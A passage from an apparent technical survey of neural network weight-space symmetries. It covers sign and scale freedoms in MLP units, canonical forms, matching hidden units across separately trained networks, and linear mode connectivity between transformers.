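In their case studies, Gerstner and Schütze still call activations positive or negative. They describe one unit of OLMo-7B as predicting the word "when" if activated negatively. If the signs of u and o were both flipped, the same unit would predict "when" if activated positively. The flip doesn't change which inputs make the unit promote "when", so that part of the description is well defined.

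They also find it surprising that another unit often activates positively, because its gate and up rows have a cosine of −0.72. Flipping the signs of u and o would make the cosine 0.72 and those activations negative, which would be just as surprising, so the observation doesn't depend on the sign convention.

The sign of the gate pre-activation is well defined, unlike the sign of the up pre-activation, and it can matter even though SiLU's negative values are small. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that reversing the sign of SiLU's negative outputs in selected neurons damaged the model more than setting them to zero.

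### Normalization before the MLP

The table covers only changes to the MLP's weights, but the gains of the normalization before the MLP affect cosines as well as row lengths. If we halve the gain and any normalization bias for the first coordinate and double the first entry of every incoming row, u in the example becomes (6, 4), and cos(u, o) rises from 0.6 to 0.83. Multiplying each entry by its gain corrects for this, as it did for row lengths.

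LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so the entries of its output sum to zero before it applies the gains. Once we have moved the gains into the rows, adding the same number to every entry of a row doesn't change the pre-activation. The row's length is therefore not well defined, even in a GELU layer, unless we first subtract each row's mean from its entries. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so adding a constant to a row can change the pre-activation.

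Gerstner and Schütze leave the normalization parameters out of their description for simplicity, and note that some models, such as OLMo, have none.

### What the ReLU group says about single units

All of these measurements assume that a single hidden unit is a sensible thing to measure. Godfrey and colleagues ask whether the intertwiner group can justify this assumption, and point to their theorem about rays, described in the ReLU section. ReLU's group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that permute the rays along the positive coordinate axes, and any finite set of rays that the group maps to itself lies along the axes.

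The group has this description because a matrix that permutes the rays sends each coordinate vector e_j to a positive multiple of some e_i. The matrix is therefore a permutation matrix times a positive diagonal matrix. Conversely, every such matrix permutes the rays.

The result about finite sets of rays depends on rescaling, so it fails for GELU. With two units, GELU's group contains only the identity and the swap of the two units. The swap exchanges the rays through (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the group maps this pair to itself although neither ray lies along an axis. With more units, permutations likewise map the set of rays through e_i + t(1, …, 1) to itself for any positive t. GELU allows fewer function-preserving changes than ReLU, so its group rules out fewer sets of directions as special.

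Identifiability gives a better reason to single out the hidden units. For generic weights, a GELU layer's function determines each unit's incoming row and outgoing column, leaving only the order of the units arbitrary. The same holds for ReLU and SwiGLU layers, apart from their free scales. This identifies the units' vectors but doesn't show whether the units correspond to concepts people recognize.

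We also can't learn from the symmetry group whether units represent concepts, because the group depends only on the activation function and the number of units. It is the same for a random network as for a trained one, and nobody expects the units of a random network to represent concepts. If training does produce concepts, the group could at most explain why they line up with single units.

### Rotating a trained layer

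The CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier instead tests whether later layers can undo a group element but not a rotation. Godfrey and colleagues ran ten trials with networks that started at about 87% accuracy. The accuracy still lost after further training, which they call the rotation penalty, was much smaller for group elements than for rotations.

After a rotation, each unit applies ReLU to a random mixture of the trained pre-activations. The larger penalty therefore suggests that the trained units are more useful to the network than random mixtures, but it does not show that people can interpret them.

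To measure interpretability, Godfrey and colleagues used network dissection, a method from Bau and colleagues (2017), which works as follows:

- Run the network on images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures and objects.
- For each unit, mark the image regions where its activation is among the highest 0.5% of all its activations across the images.
- Compare these regions with the regions labelled for each concept. If the overlap is more than 4% of their combined area, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

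Because the cutoff is a percentile, rescaling a unit by a positive factor doesn't change its score, so the score is well defined for ReLU. It would not be well defined for SwiGLU, where the factor can also be negative, because a negative factor would replace the top 0.5% with the bottom 0.5%.

They then rotated the layer's outputs by increasing amounts towards a random rotation and counted the interpretable units after each rotation. All three networks classify ImageNet photographs.

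| Network | Activation at the block outputs | Interpretable units as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| ResNet-50 without the final ReLU in each block | None | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

The two ResNet-50 results fit the idea that ReLU makes single units special. The paper's conclusion describes them as experimental evidence that the symmetry groups justify treating single units as special, while its abstract offers this only as speculation. However, removing ReLU changes more than the symmetry group. ReLU's outputs are never negative and are often exactly zero, and either property could align concepts with single units. GELU has a similar shape to ReLU but no rescaling symmetry, so testing it at the block outputs would help separate these explanations.

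The networks without the activation also had far fewer units that matched concepts, whichever directions were examined. Rotation may have done no harm partly because there were few matches to lose.

The ConvNeXt result is harder to explain. Each ConvNeXt block begins with a convolution that filters every channel separately, which singles out the channels much as a coordinatewise activation does. Yet single channels are less interpretable than random mixtures of them. The missing activation would not explain this even if it made all directions equivalent, because single channels should then be as interpretable as random mixtures.

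An appendix reports a similar increase for convolutions inside the blocks of both ResNet-50 versions, though the main text mentions only the modified version. This may also count against the explanation, depending on which convolution the authors measured, because a ReLU follows every convolution in a block except the last.

Other researchers have questioned the focus on single units for reasons unrelated to symmetry, several of which Gerstner and Schütze summarize. Millidge and Black (2022) used singular value decompositions of layer weights and often found interpretable directions that did not match single units. Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that features can be overlapping directions that a layer represents as sparse combinations of units. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) took a middle position, in which some of these combinations contain just one unit. Gerstner and Schütze show in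 case studies that some single units can be interpreted, but they chose units they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers.

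## Matching hidden units and choosing canonical forms

Suppose we want to know whether a hidden unit we studied in one network also exists in another. Separately trained networks store their units in unrelated orders and, depending on the layer, with unrelated scales and signs. We therefore need the function-preserving change to one network that brings its units closest to the other's. We can either put each network into a canonical form separately and compare the results entry by entry, or align one network directly with the other.

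### Rules for scales, signs and swaps

We put a layer into canonical form by choosing each free scale, sign and swap so that the unit satisfies a fixed rule. The table gives one set of rules, which works as long as none of the quantities involved is zero and the two entries that decide the swap differ.

| Layer | Scale | Sign | Swap | Still free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | – | – | – | Order |
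| ReLU | ‖w‖ = 1, or ‖w‖² + b² = ‖o‖² | – | – | Order |
| SwiGLU | ‖u‖ = ‖o‖ | g·u positive | – | Order |
| Bilinear | ‖w‖ = ‖v‖ = ‖o‖ | First entries of w and v positive | w has the larger first entry | Order |

Unit 1 of the earlier ReLU example has w = (1, 2), b = −1 and o = 4. Rescaling the unit so that w has length one gives w ≈ (0.45, 0.89), b ≈ −0.45 and o ≈ 8.94. Rescaling it so that (w, b) and o have equal length instead gives w ≈ (1.28, 2.56), b ≈ −1.28 and o ≈ 3.13.

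Balancing the SwiGLU unit with g = (4, 3), u = (3, 4) and o = (1, 0) gives u ≈ (1.34, 1.79) and o ≈ (2.24, 0). Balancing its copy rescaled by −2, with u = (−6, −8) and o = (−0.5, 0), gives the negatives of these vectors. Since g·u is then negative, we flip the signs of u and o and get the same canonical form.

The choice of rule affects the distance between two networks. Consider two ReLU units with the same incoming row of length 1, no bias, and outgoing weights of 1 and 2. If we keep the incoming length at 1, the distance between the units is 1. If we instead rescale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, the distance is 0.59. Both distances are well defined, but neither is the only reasonable one.

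In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) remove all symmetries from classifiers by putting them into a standard form of this kind, then measure how flat the minima are and how far apart they lie.

### Why sorting the units is unstable

We could also fix the order of the units by sorting them by some number, such as the length of the outgoing column. But if 3,072 units have lengths spread evenly between 1 and 2, neighbouring units differ by only about 0.0003, so tiny changes in the weights reorder them. If one unit moves from the bottom of the list to the top, every other unit shifts by one place, and an entry-by-entry comparison then pairs almost every unit with the wrong partner.

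Sorting hidden units by one entry can make the sorted list jump after a small weight change, because each unit is a vector and its other entries move with it. For example, if the units are (1.00, 5) and (1.01, −5), raising the first entry of the first unit by 0.02 reverses their order, and each second entry in the sorted list changes by 10. Sorting plain numbers does not cause such jumps, because two numbers must be nearly equal for a small change to swap them.

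No rule can avoid the jumps. Suppose a layer has two units with two weights each, v and −v, and a continuous rule lists v first. If we gradually rotate both by 180 degrees, the units stay different throughout, so the rule can never switch which of them it lists first. The unit that started at v ends at −v and is still listed first. The rule therefore now lists −v first, even though the layer contains the same two units as at the start.

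Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that two or more vectors have no continuous canonical form under reordering if each vector has at least two entries. They credit Zhang and colleagues (2020) with noticing this for permutations. A special case of their theorem on rotations and reflections covers sign rules for a vector with at least two entries. In SwiGLU, requiring g·u to be positive makes the canonical form jump wherever g and u become perpendicular.

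We can avoid choosing a sign by averaging a function over both signs, as in f(u, o) + f(−u, −o). Averaging over all orderings of h units would take h! terms. Dym and colleagues show that far fewer orderings are enough if the weight given to each ordering in the average changes gradually with the input. For n distinct vectors of d entries, (n − 1)d orderings suffice. For a GELU layer with 3,072 units and 1,537 weights per unit, that is still 4.7 million orderings.

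Another option is to align every network with one reference network. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), which generates new weights with a trained model, describes the aligned weights as canonical representatives. By the theorem, this form must also jump somewhere, but it can jump only where two complete matchings score equally well, whereas sorting can jump when two units tie on a single number.

### Matching as an assignment problem

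To align two layers of width h, we build an h × h similarity matrix S, where S_ij measures how similar unit i of network A is to unit j of network B. We then find the one-to-one matching with the largest total similarity. This is the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in O(h³) time.

Picking the most similar pair first and continuing greedily can give a worse result. Suppose the similarities are

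S = [0.9, 0.8; 0.8, 0.1]

Greedy matching picks 0.9 first, which leaves only 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The best matching uses the two entries of 0.8, for a total of 1.6.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) compare two sources of similarity between hidden units. For activation matching, they run both networks on the same inputs and score each pair of units, one from each network, by the inner product of their activations. The matching with the highest total score also minimizes the squared distance between the two networks' activations, because reordering units doesn't change the norm of either network's activations. They found that correlations worked equally well.

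For weight matching in a network with one hidden layer, the similarity is

S_ij = w_i·w_j′ + b_i b_j′ + o_i·o_j′

where the primes mark network B. This requires no data, and Ainsworth and colleagues found it orders of magnitude faster than activation matching, with similar results.

Comparing weights makes sense only if both networks use the same input and output coordinates. Independently trained transformers can use different coordinates in the residual stream, so Li and Shen first look for a rotation and a scale that align the residual streams, then match the hidden units. These two steps can alternate because each depends on the other. Matching hidden units by their activations doesn't need this alignment.

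### Several hidden layers

With two hidden layers, a permutation P of the first and a permutation Q of the second both affect the weight matrix between them. If ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, the total similarity without biases is

⟨W₁, PW₁′⟩ + ⟨W₂, QW₂′Pᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃, W₃′Qᵀ⟩

The middle term contains both unknown permutations, so we can't solve for either separately. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for two or more hidden layers, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total within a constant factor of the best one. Trying every ordering is infeasible, since by their count an MLP with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 of them.

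If Q is fixed, however, finding the best P is an ordinary assignment problem with the similarity matrix

W₁W₁′ᵀ + W₂ᵀQW₂′

Git Re-Basin's weight-matching algorithm uses this fact:

- Start with every permutation equal to the identity.
- Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each one, hold the other permutations fixed and solve the assignment problem.
- Repeat until no permutation changes.

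Each step raises the total or leaves it the same, and there are finitely many permutations, so the algorithm stops, usually within seconds or a few minutes. It may stop at a matching that can't be improved by changing any single layer but could be by changing two together. Because it visits layers in random order, it can also start with a middle layer before either neighbour is aligned, and so compare weights whose coordinates are still in unrelated orders.

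Ainsworth and colleagues also tried learning the permutations by minimizing the averaged network's loss. This gave the best matches but took far more computation. In *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) instead train a separate network to output the permutations in one pass. They report that its alignments are at least as good as those from existing optimization methods, and can also serve as a starting point for those methods.

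The MLPs of two transformers are easier to match if the models already share residual-stream coordinates. Within each model, every MLP reads from and writes to the residual stream, so no weight matrix directly connects the hidden units of MLPs in different layers. Matching each layer is then a separate assignment problem that we can solve exactly. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) match the SwiGLU layers of models descended from Llama 3.1 this way in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*.

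### The cost of matching only the order

Ainsworth and colleagues align only the order of units, and mention rescaling as a further symmetry whose importance remains unclear. Differences in scale can cause errors when weights are averaged. For example, averaging a ReLU unit with weights (w, o) and an equivalent copy with weights (2w, o/2) gives (1.5w, 0.75o), which contributes 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times as much as either original.

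If the factor is c instead of 2, the averaged unit's contribution is multiplied by

(1 + c)²/(4c)

This factor is 1 when c = 1, greater than 1 for every other positive c, and about 3 when c = 10. The same formula applies to the up row and outgoing column of a SwiGLU unit, where c can be negative. When c = −1, the averaged unit has u = 0 and o = 0, so it contributes nothing. When c = −2, the factor is −1/8, so the averaged unit subtracts one eighth of what each original unit adds.

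Wrong signs can also cause units to be matched incorrectly. Horoi and colleagues use the similarity g·g′ + u·u′ + o·o′ for SwiGLU units. The earlier example unit scores 25 + 25 + 1 = 51 against itself, but 25 − 50 − 0.5 = −25.5 against its copy rescaled by −2. An unrelated unit, with all three vectors perpendicular to those of the first, would score 0. Maximizing the total similarity can therefore pair the unit with an unrelated one instead of its exact equivalent.

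How much this matters depends on where the networks come from. Horoi and colleagues align models that come from the same pretrained model, so most of the units have probably kept their signs and scales. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) reorders the units of several SwiGLU layers, then averages the layers' gate, up and outgoing weights. The architecture doesn't make signs agree between layers, so weights with opposite signs could cancel when averaged.

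Positive rescaling can change a matching too. Suppose the similarities are [0.9, 0.8; 0.6, 0.7], with units of A in rows and units of B in columns. Keeping the units in order gives a total of 1.6 and swapping them gives 1.4, so the best matching keeps the order. If we multiply the activations of B's second unit by ten and divide its outgoing column by ten, the totals become 7.9 and 8.6. The best matching now swaps the units, although B still computes the same function.

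### A similarity that needs no sign or scale

Because rescaling a SwiGLU unit doesn't change the matrix o uᵀ, we can compare two units by these matrices instead of by the vectors. Their squared distance is

‖o uᵀ − o′u′ᵀ‖² = ‖o‖²‖u‖² + ‖o′‖²‖u′‖² − 2(u·u′)(o·o′)

In a one-to-one matching, each unit appears once, so the first two terms always add up to the same total. Only the last term depends on the matching. The gate row has no free sign or scale, so we can compare it directly. This gives the similarity

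S_ij = g_i·g_j′ + λ(u_i·u_j′)(o_i·o_j′)

where λ is a positive weight that we choose. A factor ν on u_j′ cancels the factor 1/ν on o_j′, whatever the sign of ν. With λ = 1, the example unit scores 25 + 25 × 1 = 50 against itself and 25 + (−50)(−0.5) = 50 against its rescaled copy. Computing all the scores takes three matrix products, and we never have to form the matrices o uᵀ.

The choice of λ matters because the two terms have different units. Dividing each by its average size over the layer is one option.

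The same idea gives a similarity for bilinear units. The inner product of two units' symmetrized tensors is

½[(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)](o·o′)

which also doesn't change when we swap the two incoming rows of either unit. For ReLU, comparing o wᵀ would be a mistake because, as noted earlier, this matrix doesn't show on which side a unit is active. Setting each incoming row's length to one and then adding inner products avoids this.

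| Layer | Similarity from activations | Similarity from weights |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | Inner product | w·w′ + bb′ + o·o′ |
| ReLU | Correlation | The same, after setting ‖w‖ = 1 |
| SwiGLU | Absolute correlation | g·g′ + λ(u·u′)(o·o′) |
| Bilinear | Absolute correlation | [(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)](o·o′) |

We can also match units using both activations and weights. If a_i lists unit i's activations on a set of inputs and o_i is its output weight vector, the unit's contributions on those inputs form the matrix o_i a_iᵀ. The similarity (a_i·a_j′)(o_i·o_j′) is the inner product of two units' contribution matrices, so the free scales, signs and swaps in all four kinds of layer don't affect it.

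Li and Shen use products of weights in this way for attention heads, whose query, key, value and output matrices can change in some ways without changing what the head computes. For MLPs, they add the inner products of incoming and outgoing weights, and write that this extends directly to gated layers, but in a gated layer the sum depends on the sign and scale of the up row. They keep the resulting permutation fixed while learning the scales, so later training cannot correct a wrong match.

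### Choosing the scale after matching

Once we know which units correspond, we still have to choose ν so that νu′ and o′/ν are as close as possible to u and o. Setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives

ν⁴‖u′‖² − ν³(u·u′) + ν(o·o′) − ‖o′‖² = 0

Horoi and colleagues solve an equation of this form to align query and key matrices, but they don't rescale SwiGLU units. If neither u′ nor o′ is zero, the equation has at least one positive and one negative solution, and we take the one that gives the smallest distance. For the example unit and its copy, that solution is ν = −1/2, and the distance is zero.

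The scale of the other network has to stay fixed during this step. Suppose two units have the same gate row and outgoing column but different up rows. Multiplying both up rows by a small number c and dividing both outgoing columns by c shrinks the distance to c‖u − u′‖, which we could make as small as we like without making the units any more alike. Li and Shen transform both networks, but they minimize the loss of the networks in between rather than the distance, and a common rescaling doesn't change that loss.

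### Absolute correlation

Sweeney handles unknown signs by matching coordinates on the absolute value of their correlation, then taking the sign from each matched pair. He applies this to residual-stream coordinates, but the same reasoning holds for SwiGLU. A coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its sign-flipped partner and about 0 with an unrelated coordinate. If two coordinates both have flipped partners, matching them correctly adds −2 to the total signed correlation, while swapping their partners adds about 0, so maximizing that total would favor the wrong match.

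Sweeney proves that when the coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two signs are negative, matching on signed correlations recovers only the coordinates with positive signs, however much data we use. With random signs, that is about half. He tested this on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters by applying a known reordering and known sign flips to the residual stream:

| Matching on | Order recovered | Signs recovered |
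|---|---|---|
| Signed correlation | 49.4–49.9% | 50.1% |
| Absolute correlation | 100% | 100% |

Recovering the change exactly took as few as 22 tokens of text on TinyLlama, and up to 500 on other models. These tests are easy in one respect, since both versions are the same model, so every coordinate has an exact partner. They also don't involve an MLP's hidden units.

In a ReLU layer, taking absolute values of the correlations would be wrong. A unit that is on when another is off can have a strong negative correlation with it, but no function-preserving rescaling turns one into the other.

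### Soft matching

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, remove this restriction with optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Each of the m units in one layer holds a mass of 1/m, and each of the n units in the other can receive 1/n. If T_ij is the mass that goes from unit i to unit j, the method minimizes

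Σ T_ij ‖a_i − a_j′‖²

where a_i and a_j′ are the units' activations on the same inputs. The square root of the minimum is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so it is a proper distance. For layers of equal width, some permutation always achieves the minimum.

When all units have equal mass, redundant units can make the distance between two layers nonzero even though the layers compute the same function. Suppose one layer has units with activations a and b, and another has two copies of a and one of b, with a's original outgoing column split between the copies so that the function is unchanged. Activation a has 1/2 of the mass in the first layer and 2/3 in the second, so a mass of 1/6 must move from b to a.

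Squared distance also requires the activations to be on comparable scales, so for SwiGLU we would have to replace it with a cost based on absolute correlation. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) lists correlation distance among the possible costs. The paper extends the method to networks of different depths by also finding a soft matching between layers.

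A soft matching T is useful for comparing networks, but applying it to the weights generally changes the function if T splits a unit's mass. Such a T mixes hidden units, and by the monomial theorem, no activation the theorem covers has this mixing in its intertwiner group.

### Networks that take weights as input

Neural functional networks, also called metanetworks, take another network's weights as input, for example to predict how accurate that network is. Reordering the network's hidden units should not affect such a prediction, so many designs build in permutation symmetry. Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* that these designs can still give different answers for two ReLU networks that differ only by rescaling, or for two tanh networks that differ only by sign flips.

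Tran and colleagues' design, Monomial-NFN, respects permutations, as well as positive rescalings for ReLU and sign flips for tanh and sine. Respecting rescalings also reduces the number of trainable parameters, because if each unit can be rescaled independently, a linear layer can combine only weights that always scale by the same factor. The number of parameters then grows linearly with the number of layers and the size of the weights, compared with quadratically in an earlier design. Tran and colleagues report results competitive with existing methods.

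*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) presents a design that handles transformers, which Monomial-NFN does not, and a dataset of more than 125,000 small trained transformers. The paper derives the full symmetry group of attention under mild conditions on the weights. For the ReLU MLP, it includes only permutations, so its network can give different predictions for two transformers whose MLP units differ only in scale.

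Canonical forms are another way to build in the symmetry. Kuipers, Byrman and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, use a metanetwork called ScaleGMN, which puts weights into a canonical form as part of its computation. They trained it to improve small image classifiers in a single pass, then repeated the training without the canonical form. The table shows their results for classifiers with tanh activations, whose units can be flipped in sign but not rescaled without changing the network's function.

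| Classifier | Measure | With canonical form | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Accuracy | 35.4% | 35.0% |
| MLP | Loss with a penalty on weight size | 1.964 | 2.074 |
| Convolutional | Accuracy | 50.3% | 51.5% |
| Convolutional | Loss with a penalty on weight size | 1.901 | 1.982 |

The canonical form helped in three of the four comparisons. The convolutional test with a penalty was inconclusive because numerical problems cut short the training run that didn't use the canonical form. Kuipers and colleagues conclude that respecting the symmetry helps more with MLPs, and suggest this is because convolutional layers have fewer such symmetries. A convolutional channel applies the same weights at every position in an image, so all its positions share one sign or scale, whereas each hidden unit of an MLP has its own.

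## How closely independently trained networks match

We can test a matching method by checking whether it recovers a known change to a network, such as a random reordering of its hidden units. We can also use it to check whether two networks trained starting from different random weights are nearly the same, apart from such changes.

The identifiability theorems help only with recovery, because they assume that the two networks compute exactly the same function. Separately trained networks rarely do, and the theorems don't limit how far apart two networks' weights can be when their functions are nearly equal. Sweeney's tests on large language models also measured only recovery.

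Two networks can produce similar outputs from quite different hidden activations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. García-Castellanos and colleagues argue that intertwiner groups partly explain why networks trained from different starting weights have similar activations. However, the algebra only describes how activations change along an orbit, so we have to measure how close separate training runs come to ending on the same orbit.

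### Stitching two networks together

Godfrey and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, reaching an accuracy of about 91.3%. For each pair, they fed the activations of one network's early layers through a map into the other network's later layers, and trained only the map. If the two networks differed only by an element of ReLU's group, a map from that group could join them with no loss of accuracy.

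The stitched networks were almost as accurate as the originals when the maps between channels could be any affine maps. When the maps could only reorder and positively rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer.

Low-rank maps lost significantly more accuracy than the group maps, which have fewer continuous parameters. For a layer with n channels, the group maps have n, while linear maps of rank one have 2n − 1. Godfrey and colleagues estimate that the family of rank-one maps is larger even after counting the many possible channel orderings in the group maps.

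The gap between group maps and affine maps suggests that one network's channels are not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's. But the success of affine maps may overstate how similar the networks are, because a map can do well in training if it lets the later layers classify the images, even if it doesn't reproduce the activations those layers originally received.

### Similarity scores

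The same study also compared activations directly. For the ReLU group, Godfrey and colleagues scaled each channel's activations to length one and found the permutation that minimizes the distance δ between the two networks' activations. The score is 1 − δ/(2√n). If c is the average cosine similarity of the matched channels, this equals

1 − √((1 − c)/2)

so matched channels that are perpendicular on average score 0.29, not 0. The table gives the scores at two depths, the cosines they imply, and the scores when any rotation or reflection is allowed.

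| Layer | ReLU-group score | Implied average cosine | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Rotations score higher because they offer more ways to align the activations. But even the best rotation leaves a large mismatch at layer 10, so the two networks' activations there are not just the same features in a rotated basis. Affine stitching can still succeed at such a layer because it can stretch some directions and discard others.

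A high similarity score means little if the measure allows too many changes for the number of inputs compared. Klabunde and colleagues relay the criticism that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps treats any two full-rank sets of activations as equivalent when the layer has more units than there are inputs.

Permutations are also flexible when they only have to fit a few inputs. García-Castellanos and colleagues cite a result that, in high dimensions, some permutation of a normally distributed random vector's coordinates closely approximates any given rotation of it, though which permutation works depends on the vector. A permutation that matches two networks on a single input is therefore almost no evidence that the networks correspond, but it becomes real evidence if it also works on thousands of other inputs.

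### Linear mode connectivity

Another test is to average the weights. If two networks have weights A and B and the loss is L, the loss barrier between them is the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1 − λ)L(B)]

Two networks with similar losses are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero. If they are language models, a barrier of 1 means that perplexity somewhere on the line between them is about 2.7 times that of either network.

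According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), others had already found low-loss paths between trained networks when Frankle and colleagues (2020) became the first to study straight ones. Loss usually rises along a straight path between the raw weights of two networks, but it often stays low once we account for symmetries. Entezari and colleagues (2022) conjectured that reordering the hidden units is generally enough to remove this rise in loss.

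The best-known support for this conjecture is Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth and colleagues. They found near-zero barriers between ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but only when the layers were many times wider than usual. They also constructed a small task with two solutions that no reordering could connect.

Even networks that compute the same function can have a barrier between them. The two versions of the earlier three-unit GELU network both output 2.79 at x = (1, 2), but averaging their weights gives at most 2.47 there, whichever of the six ways we pair their units. This can't happen for generic weights, because networks with the same function then differ only by a permutation of their units.

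A low barrier between very wide networks doesn't show that the task determines each hidden unit, because width can lower barriers even when the solution isn't unique. Suppose training drew each unit independently from one distribution, concentrated near a low-dimensional set. In wider layers, each unit would then tend to have a closer match in the other network because there are more candidates.

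### Barriers between transformers

Reordering alone often leaves large loss barriers between transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also rotates the residual stream and compares attention heads in a way that ignores invertible changes inside each head. It reports low or zero barriers between separately trained vision transformers (ViTs) and between separately trained GPT-2 models.

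Li and Shen extended this approach to larger models. After weight matching, they fixed the order of the attention heads and MLP units. They then used gradient descent to adjust the continuous symmetries of both models so that points on the line between their weights had low loss. These adjustments don't change the function that either model computes.

| Pair | Raw barrier | After weight matching | After learning |
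|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| HuggingFaceFW 1.8B | 7.50 | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

The barriers in the first row are for image classification, and the rest are for predicting Wikipedia text. Some pairs also differ in their training data. One Pythia model was trained on a collection of text, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two HuggingFaceFW models were trained on different collections.

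The loss barriers that remain after the symmetries are learned probably make the language models look more compatible than they are. Li and Shen learned the symmetries on WikiText and measured the barriers on its test set. This learning can fit the models between the endpoints to WikiText, but it can't improve the endpoints themselves, because their functions are fixed. For Pythia 6.9B, perplexity is about 13 at both endpoints, 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line and 15.7 in the middle. The rise in loss is 0.18 when measured from the endpoints and 0.48 when measured from the lowest sampled point on the line.

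The loss is larger on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia 1B scores 83.9%, while the interpolated model scores 64.4% after matching and 35.5% without it. On ARC-Easy, also a set of science questions, the scores are 56.7%, 37.2% and 29.1%, in the same order. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't yet mean the interpolated model keeps these abilities.

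### What matching the MLP units adds

Weight matching, which sets the order of the MLP neurons, barely reduced the barriers and sometimes raised them. Nearly all of the reduction came from learning other changes while that order stayed fixed. On ViT-Base, learning only the residual stream's rotation and scale reduced the barrier from 6.50 to 1.48, and also learning the changes inside attention heads reduced it to 0.82. On Pythia 160M, the barrier fell from 6.04 to 0.37 and then to 0.18.

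The MLP ordering may still matter. If two MLPs read and write in different residual-stream coordinates, averaging them fails however well we pair their units, so a good ordering may help only after the residual streams are aligned. Learning the rotation with the MLP units in random order would test this, but Li and Shen don't report such a run. When they let the orderings change during learning, none of them changed.

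The two pairs with gated MLPs, HuggingFaceFW 1.8B and OLMo-7B, have higher barriers than every Pythia pair above 14 million parameters. Unmatched signs could be one cause, since Li and Shen's weight matching is sensitive to the arbitrary signs of the up rows. The gated models also differ from the Pythia models in other ways, so this explanation needs a separate test.

Horoi and colleagues matched SwiGLU units and attention heads before transferring reasoning skills between models with 8 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of a Llama 3.1 model from those of a version with reasoning training, then added the difference to Tulu 3, which is also derived from Llama 3.1. Matching raised the average over six benchmarks by only about one point, mostly through gains on two sets of competition problems. The gain may be small because the models share an origin, and the experiment doesn't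 separate the effect of matching MLP units from that of matching attention heads.

### The argument that minimal solutions must align

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that minimal networks that solve sufficiently hard tasks inevitably have matching hidden units. They call two layers weakly aligned if an injective affine map turns one network's pre-activations into the other's on every task input. The layers are strongly aligned if this map matches individual units, up to a nonzero factor for ReLU and exactly for softplus.

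Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two consecutive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for every unit that the task uses. A ReLU unit is used if some inputs turn it on and others turn it off, and its outgoing column is not zero. The proof for ReLU follows the kinks:

- If network A uses a unit with pre-activation z_j, A's next-layer pre-activations have a kink where z_j = 0.
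- B's next-layer pre-activations are an injective affine function of A's, so they have the same kink.
- B can produce a kink only where one of its own units switches on or off, so one of them must switch exactly where z_j = 0.
- That unit's pre-activation is an affine function of A's pre-activations, so it must be a multiple of z_j.

The multiple may be negative, so the theorem also counts some pairs that ReLU's intertwiner group does not relate. The inputs must also cover enough of the layer's activation space to reveal the kinks.

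Softplus has no kinks, so the proof uses its curvature instead. The proof assumes that each counted unit has a varying pre-activation and a nonzero outgoing column, and that there are no duplicate units, opposite units or cancelling sign flips.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number m of used units in a layer that can bring the loss down to a given level. In a layer of width d, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the units align. An easy task may need few units, which makes the guaranteed fraction small.

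Their second theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer. If every earlier layer is minimal, meaning roughly that its units' functions can be told apart, strong alignment spreads backwards through the network for all weights outside a set of measure zero.

For ReLU, this minimality condition must exclude networks with the hidden kinks described earlier, because moving a hidden kink breaks the match between hidden layers without changing the output. Hidden kinks occur on open sets of weights, so the condition excludes a lot. Networks with hidden kinks need not have dead or duplicate units, so minimality must mean more than the absence of such units.

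Real networks match only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also bound the share of units that align to accuracy θ. If the mismatch at the last layer is e and can grow by at most a factor L at each step backwards, then k layers earlier this share is at least

1 − e²L^(2k)/((1 − θ)²d)

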